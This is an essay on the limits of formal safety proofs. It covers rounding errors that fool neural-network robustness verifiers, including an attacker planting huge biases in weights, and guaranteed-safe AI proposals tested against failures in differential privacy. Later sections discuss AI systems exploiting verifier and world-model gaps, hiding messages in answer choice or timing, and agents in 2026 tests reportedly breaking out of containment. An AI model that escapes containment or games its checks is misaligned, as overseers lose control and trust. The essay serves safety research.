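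Verifiers that are not complete might avoid this problem, because they exaggerate how much the network's scores can change. One such method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the margin changes. If an image moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L · d. The certificate for a radius r then requires only that

margin > L · r.

To find L, the verifier computes how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplies these factors together. The output usually changes much less than L allows, because the difference between two inputs is rarely stretched by the maximum factor in every layer.

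*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a verifier of this kind and proves it correct with Dafny, a language that checks proofs about programs. The verifier calculates L once for each network and then checks each output against it. It does all its arithmetic with exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors of its own, which solves the first of the two rounding problems. But the proof still assumes that the network calculates with real numbers.

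### Three searches for false certificates

Toby Murray, one of the developers, later tested whether L is exaggerated enough to cover the network's rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes three searches, each on three networks: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

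Murray first searched for any false certificate. He moved a test image across the boundary where the network's answer changes, then narrowed the gap between a point on each side until only rounding separated a certified point from one with a different answer. He stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network, with radii from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6.

These radii are far too small to matter for image files. Pixel values in ordinary files are multiples of 1/255, so two different images are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. But the result shows that overestimating L does not make the certificates correct. The radii also depended on the number format. Murray found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009 with 16-bit numbers, and from about 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 with 64-bit numbers.

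The second search came closer to normal use. Murray took every test image that the verifier certified at the network's standard radius (0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for photographs) and looked for another valid image within that radius to which the network gave a different answer. He found none on the ordinarily trained networks. This result is reassuring and is the best available evidence about accidental failure, though the search could have missed such images.

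For the third search, Murray acted as an attacker who controls the weights. The original networks had no biases. He gave every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network a bias of one million and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. But 32-bit numbers close to one million are 1/16 apart, so a value of 0.73 becomes 0.75 when the program adds the bias. The output layer then multiplies and adds these large numbers, which adds more error. After the subtraction, the original signal remains, but with errors about a million times as large as before.

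The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. Biases don't affect L, so the verifier used the same L as before, and it certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. With even larger biases, he refuted 204 certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the photograph network, which was 7.9% of the photograph network's certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since this search could also have missed some.

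A reviewer who inspected the altered networks would probably notice biases of a million or more, which Murray made no attempt to disguise. But the verifier is supposed to make such inspection unnecessary.

### Slack

The certificate's slack is the amount by which an image passes the check, or its margin minus L · r. Suppose the margin is 2, L is 4 and the radius r is 0.3. The margin can fall by at most 1.2, which leaves slack of 0.8. If rounding changes the margin by a millionth, the certificate remains correct. But if somebody alters the network so that rounding errors are a million times as large, rounding can change the margin by about 1, and the slack may not be enough.

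At a radius of 10^−7, the same L lets the margin fall by at most 4 × 10^−7, so an attacker can obtain a certificate for an image with a margin of only 5 × 10^−7. The slack is 10^−7, which is less than a rounding error of a millionth. The overestimate in L doesn't prevent a false certificate either, because its effect shrinks with the radius. This is why Murray found false certificates for unaltered networks only at very small radii.

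The ordinary certificates for these networks therefore seem to be correct, but they hold because the rounding errors happen to be small, which the verifier never checks. It issued almost the same certificates for the network with small errors and the network with large ones.

A larger L would not solve the problem, because the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can change its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, but the check would still approve some image if the radius was small enough.

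Slack helps here because a small error in a score causes an equally small error in the margin. It would not help with the Laplace mechanism in differential privacy (DP), where choosing a much smaller epsilon than necessary would add no protection against Mironov's attack.

### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray repaired the verifier by calculating an upper limit on the network's rounding error and requiring at least that much slack. Write m(x) for the margin that real-number arithmetic would give at an image x, and m̂(x) for the margin of the running network. Let E limit the difference between the two at x, and let E′ limit it at every image x′ within the radius r. Then

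m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E′

≥ m(x) − L · r − E′

≥ m̂(x) − E − L · r − E′.

The verifier issues a certificate only if the last line is above zero, so the new check is

m̂(x) > L · r + E + E′.

The proof goes from the running network to the real-number network, uses L there, and goes back, so it needs an error limit for each step between the two networks. The earlier argument about a DP program within total variation distance η of an ideal mechanism has the same structure, so η appears in it twice.

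To find E and E′, the verifier works through the network one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible error in the numbers entering a layer, the largest possible error in the numbers leaving it is

α · D + β.

Here α is roughly the most the layer can stretch its input, and β bounds the new rounding errors the layer makes. The input image has no error, so D starts at zero. Because β grows with the size of the numbers the layer handles, the bound becomes enormous for a network with biases of a million. The formula holds for any order of addition.

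Floating-point numbers have a largest finite value, and the error formula fails if a result exceeds it. The verifier therefore has to rule this out before using the formula. It goes layer by layer, checking each one, calculating its error limit, and using that limit to check the next.

The repaired verifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted. It issued no certificates for the three altered networks at the standard radii.

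### What the repair costs

The new check also rejects some images that are probably safe, because E and E′ assume the worst possible rounding at every step. Before deployment, the developers can reject fewer of these images by also running the network on each image in 64-bit arithmetic. They measure how far the 32-bit results differ from the 64-bit ones and how large the numbers inside the network get. The certificates remain sound when the developers use these measurements in place of some worst-case assumptions.

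Murray tested six networks with 32-bit arithmetic. The last three columns show the share of test items that each check certified.

| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case limits | Limits with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
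| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The photograph network lost more than half of its certificates under the worst-case limits. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers but lost only about one percentage point. The difference comes from the images. The error limit grows with the length of the image as a vector, while the original requirement L · r grows with the radius. That length is about 207 times the radius for the photographs and 35 times for the characters.

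Checking an image took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The verifier also has to calculate, once per network, how much each layer can stretch its input. This had taken tens of hours for the photograph network with exact fractions. Murray switched the slowest part to 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven limit on its rounding error, which reduced the time to 19.5 seconds.

An older tool, ERAN, can also account for the network's rounding. It allows for rounding in each product it analyses, and these allowances grow quickly in deep and wide networks. In Murray's comparison, ERAN kept 99.6% of its certificates for correctly classified digits once it allowed for 32-bit rounding, but only 7.3% for the photographs and 1.3% for the 47 classes of characters. Murray was comparing ERAN with his own program, but the modified version of ERAN he used underestimates 32-bit rounding, which favours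 ERAN.

Neither tool could certify anything with 16-bit arithmetic. Each 16-bit operation can be off by one part in 2,048, and a neuron in the first layer of the photograph network adds up 3,072 products, so the worst-case limit on the total error is larger than the numbers themselves. This seriously restricts the tools' use, because operators often run large networks with 16-bit or even smaller numbers to save memory and time. The actual errors are probably far below the limit, but a verifier cannot rely on that without a proof.

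### The machine that the new proof assumes

The new theorem describes floating-point arithmetic instead of real numbers, so its idealized model is much closer to the running network. It still assumes that every operation follows the standard rounding rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, another common machine learning library, breaks these rules in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic by replacing subnormal numbers, the very small ones that slowed down Fuzz, with zero, so he ran his experiments with a different library. He also derived slightly larger error limits that cover both kinds of arithmetic, but no proof checker has confirmed them. The theory still doesn't cover processors that combine several operations into one or use their own special routines.

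The proof checker Rocq has confirmed the main theorems, but the verifier itself is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray developed both the proofs and the program with AI tools. Rocq checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so a person mainly has to make sure that the definitions and theorems are the intended ones. The Python code has no such check, but Murray audited the new parts by hand. With the rounding limits left out, the code gave exactly the same results as the verified Dafny program on three networks.

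A developer can also avoid floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which calculate with whole numbers. As long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold, whole-number addition gives the same result in any order and on any machine, so neither the precision detector nor the order detector would work. The verifier must then analyse the quantized network itself, and Jin and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones.

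## Whether the lesson carries over to guaranteed-safe AI

The proofs for differential privacy (DP) programs and certified networks concern narrow properties, such as how much one published figure reveals or whether a label stays the same for nearby images. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for proving the much broader claim that an AI system will not cause harm outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and set out its general design.

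### World model, specification and verifier

A GS AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each output it proposes, against the world model and the specification, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

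For a self-driving car, the world model describes the road, the weather, other vehicles and nearby people. The specification is a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The verifier tries to prove that the car obeys the rules in every situation the model allows, or that the probability of breaking them is below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose that limit, ideally through public deliberation.

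"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and counts only the top three levels as strong enough. Ordinary tests and automated searches for failures rank lower. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct for the world model. On a separate scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved to be a faithful simplification of physics is at level 4.

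The idealized model for the hospital's noisy count consisted of one number and one random variable, but the definition of GS AI requires a world model that covers every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect this model to be exact. It can assign probabilities to several competing theories. Where people are too complicated to predict, it can list possible behaviours without probabilities, and the proof must then hold for all of them. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ.

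### The claim that nothing else will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further, calling such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools turn these into ordinary code with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware runs powerful code only if it has such a proof. An AI may write the code and the proof but not the program that checks the proof. That checker can be very small, and one for the proof language MetaMath has 300 lines.

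Their argument that proof is necessary starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a malicious and sufficiently powerful AI may well find. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs.

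Tegmark and Omohundro also list easier goals for the near future, including software with provable guarantees about what information it reveals and when. DP is a guarantee of this kind, so its record is evidence about the easier part of their programme.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to let AI help run things like energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" verifying the AI's outputs. ARIA hoped successful examples would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

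ARIA has since changed the programme's aims. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award to develop specialised AI for this process and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

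Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, where she calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct, and it is due to end in late 2027.

An ARIA funding round that opened in September 2026 offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Teams must build security-critical software and prove its key properties under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate red team will then attack each system, according to ARIA's call for proposals. Some earlier projects on physical systems are continuing, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, but the new money is for proofs about software.

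### The argument from differential privacy

The case for doubting GS AI guarantees on the strength of DP's record has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof establishes a property of a model, and the real system may differ from the model.
2. The models in DP were short and exact, and DP systems still failed because of assumptions that nobody had listed or checked.
3. World models for AI are much larger and less exact.
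4. A capable AI system may itself search for gaps between the model and the world.
5. Therefore a safety guarantee does not limit the real risk unless somebody has checked its assumptions.

Let p be the proven limit on the probability of harm when all the assumptions hold, and let q be the probability that at least one of them fails. The real probability of harm is then at most p + q. A verifier might reduce p to one in a billion, but if q is 1%, the limit is still just over 1%. If nobody can even roughly estimate q, the proof puts no limit on the real probability of harm. That probability may be much lower than p + q, because many failed assumptions do no harm.

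*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers used formal verification before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

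The conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The failures in differential privacy, the size of world models and the possibility of a hostile AI are reasons to expect that q is too large to ignore.

### Proofs about physical machines

Gödel's theorem applies to a formal description of the hardware, not to the machine itself. If that description gives every addition the same running time, a proof that the program's timing reveals nothing can be correct while the real processor leaks data, as happened with Fuzz. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write as if a proof could cover the machine itself. They compare their special hardware to the laws of physics and say that it would be physically impossible for a system to violate its specification. But they acknowledge part of the problem in their open research questions, which include how to bound the errors in describing a physical device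 as a computation and how to prove that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first premise. Their guarantees hold relative to a world model, and they mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

This worry goes too far when it extends to future changes in physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggested that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues give the good answer that today's theories appear completely accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. No attack on DP software depended on new physics. The attackers used ordinary properties of computers that somebody had left out of the model.

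Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that a safety proof describes that machine. The wiring might differ from the design, or the manufacturer might have added a backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Ammann treats this as an open problem too, and writes that other parties need good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". A digital signature can link a proof to a particular program file, but it can't show that the chip running the file matches its design.

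### Faults that researchers found and repaired

DP's failures can also be read more hopefully, as a normal stage in the growth of a young technology. Researchers looked for faults and published the ones they found, and developers repaired many of them. The definition itself survived, and some companies now use noise samplers with machine-checked proofs.

This is a fair description of what happened, but the process was slow. Ten years after Mironov explained why filling the gaps in floating-point noise doesn't work, Haney and colleagues found two major libraries using that repair. Fuzz's timing defence went unbroken for four years. People were using such software in the meantime, which was tolerable because a leak from one statistical database does limited damage and the next version can be better.

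Dalrymple and colleagues argue for theory over trial and error by pointing out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers could also examine the bridges that fell. Advocates of GS AI want guarantees above all for systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe and might leave no chance to improve the model. DP's history gives some reason to hope that researchers will eventually find the missing assumptions, but little reason to expect this before anyone relies on the guarantee.

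Defenders of GS AI can also say that the comparison is unfair, because most of the DP programs that failed had only pencil-and-paper proofs. There is good evidence that a machine-checked proof that reaches down to the code greatly reduces what people have to trust. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The studies of verified software also found few faults in the verified parts.

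This objection is strongest where the specification is short and most of the risk is in the code, so it supports ARIA's move to cybersecurity. It is weaker for an AI that manages a hospital or a power grid, because people also have to trust the world model. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs grow. Those fit on a page or two for a noise sampler, but for a hospital they include a description of its patients and staff.

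### Deliberately cautious models

A large model can be wrong about many details and still be good enough if it is cautious. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop, and its world model allows every pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car always keeps at least 6 metres between pedestrians and the stretch of road it needs for stopping, it can't hit anyone in the model. The proof doesn't depend on what pedestrians want or where they are looking, so it covers distracted adults and small children too.

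Engineers call a model a sound overapproximation when it includes everything that can happen, along with much that never will. Interval arithmetic applies the same principle to rounding errors.

Overapproximation answers one of Dickson's objections, that nobody could collect enough data to start an accurate simulation. Dickson mentions a Google project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping only about a millionth of a human brain, but the car doesn't need a map of anyone's brain.

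The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are true. A sprinter can run at 8 metres per second, and ice can double the stopping time. Raising the assumed speed to 8 metres per second increases the required distance to 16 metres, which would make it hard to drive through a town. When Murray made his robustness verifier account for worst-case rounding errors, the network for photographs lost more than half its certificates. Rounding is an easy case because a published standard sets an exact limit on the error of each operation, whereas no standard limits what pedestrians do.

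Caution helps least with systems that talk to people. A person could do almost anything after reading a chatbot's advice, including something terrible. A model that allows every reaction is sound, but no useful chatbot could pass a check against it. Any narrower model relies on assumptions about human psychology that may be false. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a robust specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. The approach fits better where the science is well understood and individual decisions matter less, as in much of the management of energy networks.

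DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that refuse to make a sequence without a proof that it is safe. Dickson replies that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the biology such proposals require "wildly past the state of the art".

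A cautious model can test for something much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee requires a list of pathogens but no simulated patients. A stricter machine could reject any sequence unless a conservative test showed that the sequence couldn't help a virus enter human cells, but it would also reject some useful medical products.

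These replies answer Dickson's point about simulation, but they weaken the guarantee from "cannot make anything harmful" to "cannot make anything on this list". A proof that covers only viruses is still worth having, but DNA can cause harm in other ways, as Dickson notes. Fuzz's designers faced the same difficulty when they tried to list everything that could affect a program's running time.

### How model errors add up

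Differential privacy guarantees are unusually fragile because they limit the ratio of an output's probabilities under two datasets, and a single output that is possible under only one of them can make that ratio infinite. Guaranteed-safe AI usually limits the probability of harm, so a small error in the model should make the guarantee only slightly wrong.

To see when this is true, suppose that at every step, the model's probabilities for what happens next are within total variation distance η of the real ones. Suppose also that this holds whatever has happened so far and whatever the AI does. Then, over n steps,

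Pr[harm in the world] ≤ Pr[harm in the model] + nη.

The proof replaces the model with the real world one step at a time, and each replacement changes the probability of harm by at most η. The resulting bound resembles the earlier one for a DP program that is close to an ideal mechanism, except that no factor of e^ε multiplies the error.

The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a plan of n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most μ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − μ)^n. If the system takes one step per second and μ is one in a million, the formula guarantees about a 92% chance of safety for a day but only about 55% for a week.

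Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a short period and shutting it down if it does not pass the next check. This makes each proof easier, but seven daily guarantees of 92% amount to only about 56% for the week unless somebody notices the model's errors in between. A monitor may catch these errors if they show up in its measurements before they cause harm.

Finding η is the hardest part. The guarantee weakens gradually only if η is small in every situation the AI can bring about, and good predictions in ordinary situations do not establish that. In DP, the noisy counts were accurate to many digits, but the additive allowance, delta, still did not help against Mironov's attack.

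Similarly, a model of a power grid may predict demand very well for ten years and still be wrong about a rare kind of failure. If that failure never occurred in those 3,650 days, the data rule out a daily probability above about 1 in 1,200, with 95% confidence, but they can't establish that the probability is as low as one in a million. For rarer events, η has to come from theory or expert judgement, so it becomes another assumption.

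### When the system looks for the gaps

An outsider may attack a DP program, but the program itself does not look for ways to leak data. A capable AI system might look for ways around its specification, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro assume a hostile AI from the start. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. Dalrymple argues that during training, a trusted proof checker is harder to "reward hack" (satisfy without doing the real task) than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

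Both points are right, and they are good reasons to use proof checkers. However, proof checkers verify only the step from the model to the theorem. An AI can produce a valid proof that its plan meets the specification and still cause harm that the specification or the world model leaves out.

An AI can exploit a verifier's errors without any ill intent. Suppose a flaw in the world model makes the verifier approve one harmful plan in every million it sees. If the AI proposes plans at random, a harmful one will rarely get through. But if it searches ten million plans for the one with the greatest benefit, about ten of them will be harmful plans that the verifier would approve. The AI may well choose one of those, because ignoring a real danger often makes a plan look cheaper or faster. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, which may have to be highly accurate when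 the system is good at planning.

Murray searched for false certificates from neural network verifiers, and at the standard radii he found them only after altering the networks' weights. A verifier's reliability on ordinary systems is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on a system that somebody, or the system itself, has adapted to the verifier's weaknesses.

A safety guarantee for an AI might assume, among other things, that the AI is isolated. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, even though the tests were supposed to stay contained.

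Dalrymple and colleagues ingeniously reply that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, it must be possible to model the relevant part of the world accurately, so people should be able to build such a model too. But the world model must be accurate about every route an attacker could take, while the attacker has to be right about only one. The developers of three DP libraries needed to get the whole distribution right, and Haney and colleagues broke all three with one simple check. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

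Another defence is to limit how the AI can communicate. People could accept an answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI could then give or withhold that answer, but it could not hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. The proof would cover only the content of the answer. The AI might still convey information through when it answers, so timing would need a separate defence, as it does with DP.

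The fourth premise matters more for some systems than for others. If an AI writes a firewall and a proof checker approves it, the firewall does not plan, so the worry applies mainly to the AI that wrote it. If an AI controls a factory, it can keep looking for gaps as long as it runs.

### The same gaps without a proof

Every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee some property, then presumably no other method can ensure it either.

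Testing has its own gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Even this is generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time, and 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Conditions may also change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

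But road tests and proofs have different gaps. A road test uses real tyres, wiring and floating-point arithmetic, so it can reveal failures from causes that nobody has thought of, although it can miss rare situations. A proof covers every situation in the model, however rare, but doesn't cover causes of failure that the model leaves out. Testing and proof therefore work best together. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software and objects only to treating it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

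The argument from DP therefore gives no reason to prefer unproven systems, but it does weaken Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path. If a proof always leaves some risk q that an assumption is false, it cannot provide the certainty that would set it apart from every other method, so people have to compare the methods' total risks. An easy measure that reduces q, such as a physical limit on what a machine can do, may be worth more than a better proof.

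Dickson also predicted in 2024 that AI would not give major help with formal verification for the most serious threats until it was superintelligent. This looks too pessimistic for proofs about software. Murray, for example, used AI tools to develop the machine-checked proofs for his robustness verifier. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling the physical world, and writing proofs faster does not show that a world model is true.

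### Whether an experiment could refute the guarantee

Suppose a developer promises that the probability of harm is below p if the world model is right. No accident can refute this promise, because the developer can always blame the world model. The definition of GS AI rules out this excuse by requiring the world model to cover every relevant effect. If an effect that nobody modelled causes harm, the system did not have the guarantee.

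A privacy audit runs a program many times to check whether it exceeds a claimed limit on privacy loss. GS AI would also come with a claimed limit, but rerunning the system to test it is much harder. Suppose the developer of a thousand identical systems claims that each has at most a one in a million chance per year of causing a disaster. If the true chance is ten times higher, the first disaster will take about a hundred years on average. If it is far higher than that, a disaster may come soon and be strong evidence against the claim, but the guarantee was meant to prevent that disaster. Running the AI a million times in a simulator avoids the danger, but if the simulator is the same world model the guarantee relies on, the test cannot reveal the model's errors.

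The assumptions are easier to refute than the overall number. One video of a sprinter disproves the claim that pedestrians never exceed 3 metres per second. Timing a program with a stopwatch may disprove the claim that it always takes the same time. World models also predict many harmless everyday events, which testers can count, so they can find a failed prediction without anyone getting hurt. A failed prediction removes the support for the guarantee, though it does not show that the system is dangerous.

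ARIA's cybersecurity projects come closest to a privacy audit. The red team can attack the actual software as often as it likes, and the developers have to state in advance what an attacker may do. If the red team breaks a proven property, either something the proof relied on is wrong or, if the attack used means that weren't permitted, the developers' list was too narrow. As in DP, surviving the attacks does not prove that the guarantee is true.

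Such tests require a precise claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose household robots and medical advisers with safety guarantees, but they describe the world model for each in a single sentence. The medical adviser's is "a model of the human body" and of environmental factors, which is too imprecise for any experiment to refute.

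## What a guarantee for a deployed system should state

A differential privacy (DP) claim that gives only an exact epsilon can still be too vague to test. In the December 2023 draft of their guidelines on DP, Near and colleagues convert a single guarantee to an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 1 in 100, and also to an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of 10^−20. Both conversions are correct, so a company that reports only epsilon can pick the figure it prefers. Epsilon alone also doesn't specify the program, machine or observer the guarantee covers, and most failures of DP software involved one of these.

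### Eight lines of a full claim

Those failures suggest that a developer should write down eight things:

1. The property, with every parameter and definition it depends on. For DP, these include delta, the definition of neighbouring datasets, and any other releases from the same data.
2. The idealized model that the proof describes. People who quoted the wrong epsilon for shuffled training would have had to write "Poisson sampling" here, and a reader could have compared that with the code.
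3. What an observer or attacker can see and do.
4. The arithmetic and hardware that the proof assumes.
5. The rest of the trusted computing base (TCB).
6. How somebody checked each assumption, or an admission that nobody did.
7. The exact version of the software and its settings. SmartNoise SQL turned on floating-point noise that the library beneath it had turned off, so the library's name alone would not have been enough.
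8. The tests and the inputs used in them. A test that adds only patients of ordinary ages can't find a bug that needs an age of 4,000.

A developer who has to state which kind of arithmetic the program uses may notice that the proof uses real numbers and the program doesn't. Developers still can't list assumptions they haven't noticed.

### What the NIST guidelines ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final guidelines in March 2025. NIST says its changes made the draft's language more precise. The final version keeps the draft's list of privacy hazards and its pyramid of factors that a guarantee depends on.

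In the draft, epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top of the pyramid. Correct algorithms and protection against side channels are below them, and access control, trust in the people involved and data collection are at the bottom. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so anyone evaluating a privacy claim has to examine them all.

According to the draft, the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than epsilon. In its example, a coffee stand sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the guarantee protects single purchases, an observer may still learn whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. A limit on each person's purchases per day protects one day's behaviour but not a daily habit. Near and colleagues recommend protecting all of a person's data by default.

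They also want developers who convert a guarantee from one form to another to report the original parameters, so that others can redo the conversion with a different delta. They warn that a guarantee becomes meaningless if any of its trust assumptions is false. The usual form of DP, for example, assumes that an organisation keeps the raw data safe.

The draft's section on implementation covers rounding, running time, and databases that reveal a person through an error message. It doesn't discuss weak random number generators. Its main advice is to use well-tested libraries instead of writing new code. That is sensible, but a guarantee still needs the lines on versions and tests, since the 2026 audit of 12 such libraries found 13 violations.

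The guidelines therefore cover much of the first three lines and part of the fourth. They are advisory, and Near and colleagues describe the draft as a first step towards a standard that would include audits of the software itself.

### "This release has epsilon 1"

If a hospital says this about its count of patients with an illness, a reader can't tell whether the guarantee protects patients or single visits. A full claim might look like this:

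| Line | Full claim | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Epsilon 1 and delta 0 if the random bits are perfect. Neighbouring datasets differ by all the records of one patient, added or removed. No other release uses these data. | A privacy expert can check the definitions. Only someone with access to the hospital's records can look for other releases. |
| Model | The exact count plus whole-number Laplace noise of scale 1 | Anyone can run a proof checker on the published proof. |
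| Observer | Sees one figure, published at nine in the morning, and may read the source code, but cannot reach the hospital's machines | Anyone can check the time. An outside security team can try to get in. |
| Arithmetic and hardware | Whole numbers that never overflow, and random bytes that nobody can predict | A programmer can inspect the number formats and test what happens if the random source fails. Nobody can prove that the bytes are unpredictable. |
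| TCB | The query code, the noise sampler as translated into Python, the interpreter, the operating system and the processor | An auditor can compare the list with the installed software. |
| Checks | A machine-checked proof for the sampler's algorithm, two reviewers for the query code, none for the processor | The auditor can rerun the proof and read the reviews. |
| Version | A digital fingerprint of the program, its libraries and its settings | Anyone with the files can recompute the fingerprint, which changes if a file does. |
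| Tests | 10,000 replays with one patient added or removed, some with many visits, and a million ordinary runs on each of two datasets | An auditor with the code can repeat them on invented data. |

The million runs are a useful test of the noise. At epsilon 1, the system should report 101 or more in 73.1% of runs if the true count is 101 and in 26.9% if it is 100. With a million runs on each dataset, a tester can estimate the epsilon for this comparison to within about 0.004. That would reveal noise of the wrong scale, but probably not a very rare fault.

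The patients themselves can check very little. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement cryptographically without revealing the data behind it, could show them that the hospital ran the program it described. But as Cebere and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't show that the program's privacy guarantee is true.

The line about the observer is harder to fill in when insiders can watch the system. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) identify several side channels in their own platform that a hypothetical insider could use to get around the platform's DP guarantees. They show how DP can also mitigate two of these channels, and their open-source library already includes one of the fixes. A claim for such a platform needs separate entries for the public and for insiders, because the guarantee may differ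 between them.

### "This image is certified robust at radius 0.3"

Toby Murray used a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The radius means little without a definition of distance. With the usual straight-line distance, an attacker can change one pixel by up to 76 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 784 pixels by two steps each. Some researchers instead measure the largest change to any single pixel, and under that measure the attacker can change every pixel by 76 steps.

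A full claim that uses Murray's repaired verifier might look like this:

| Line | Full claim | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The network gives the same label to every image within a straight-line distance of 0.3. The label itself may be wrong. | A reader can compare this with the definition in the proof. |
| Model | A network of simple layers that calculates with floating-point numbers | Anyone can rerun the proof checker, but a person has to read the definitions. |
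| Attacker | Chooses the pixel values that enter the network, but cannot change the network or the program | The customer can check who has access. |
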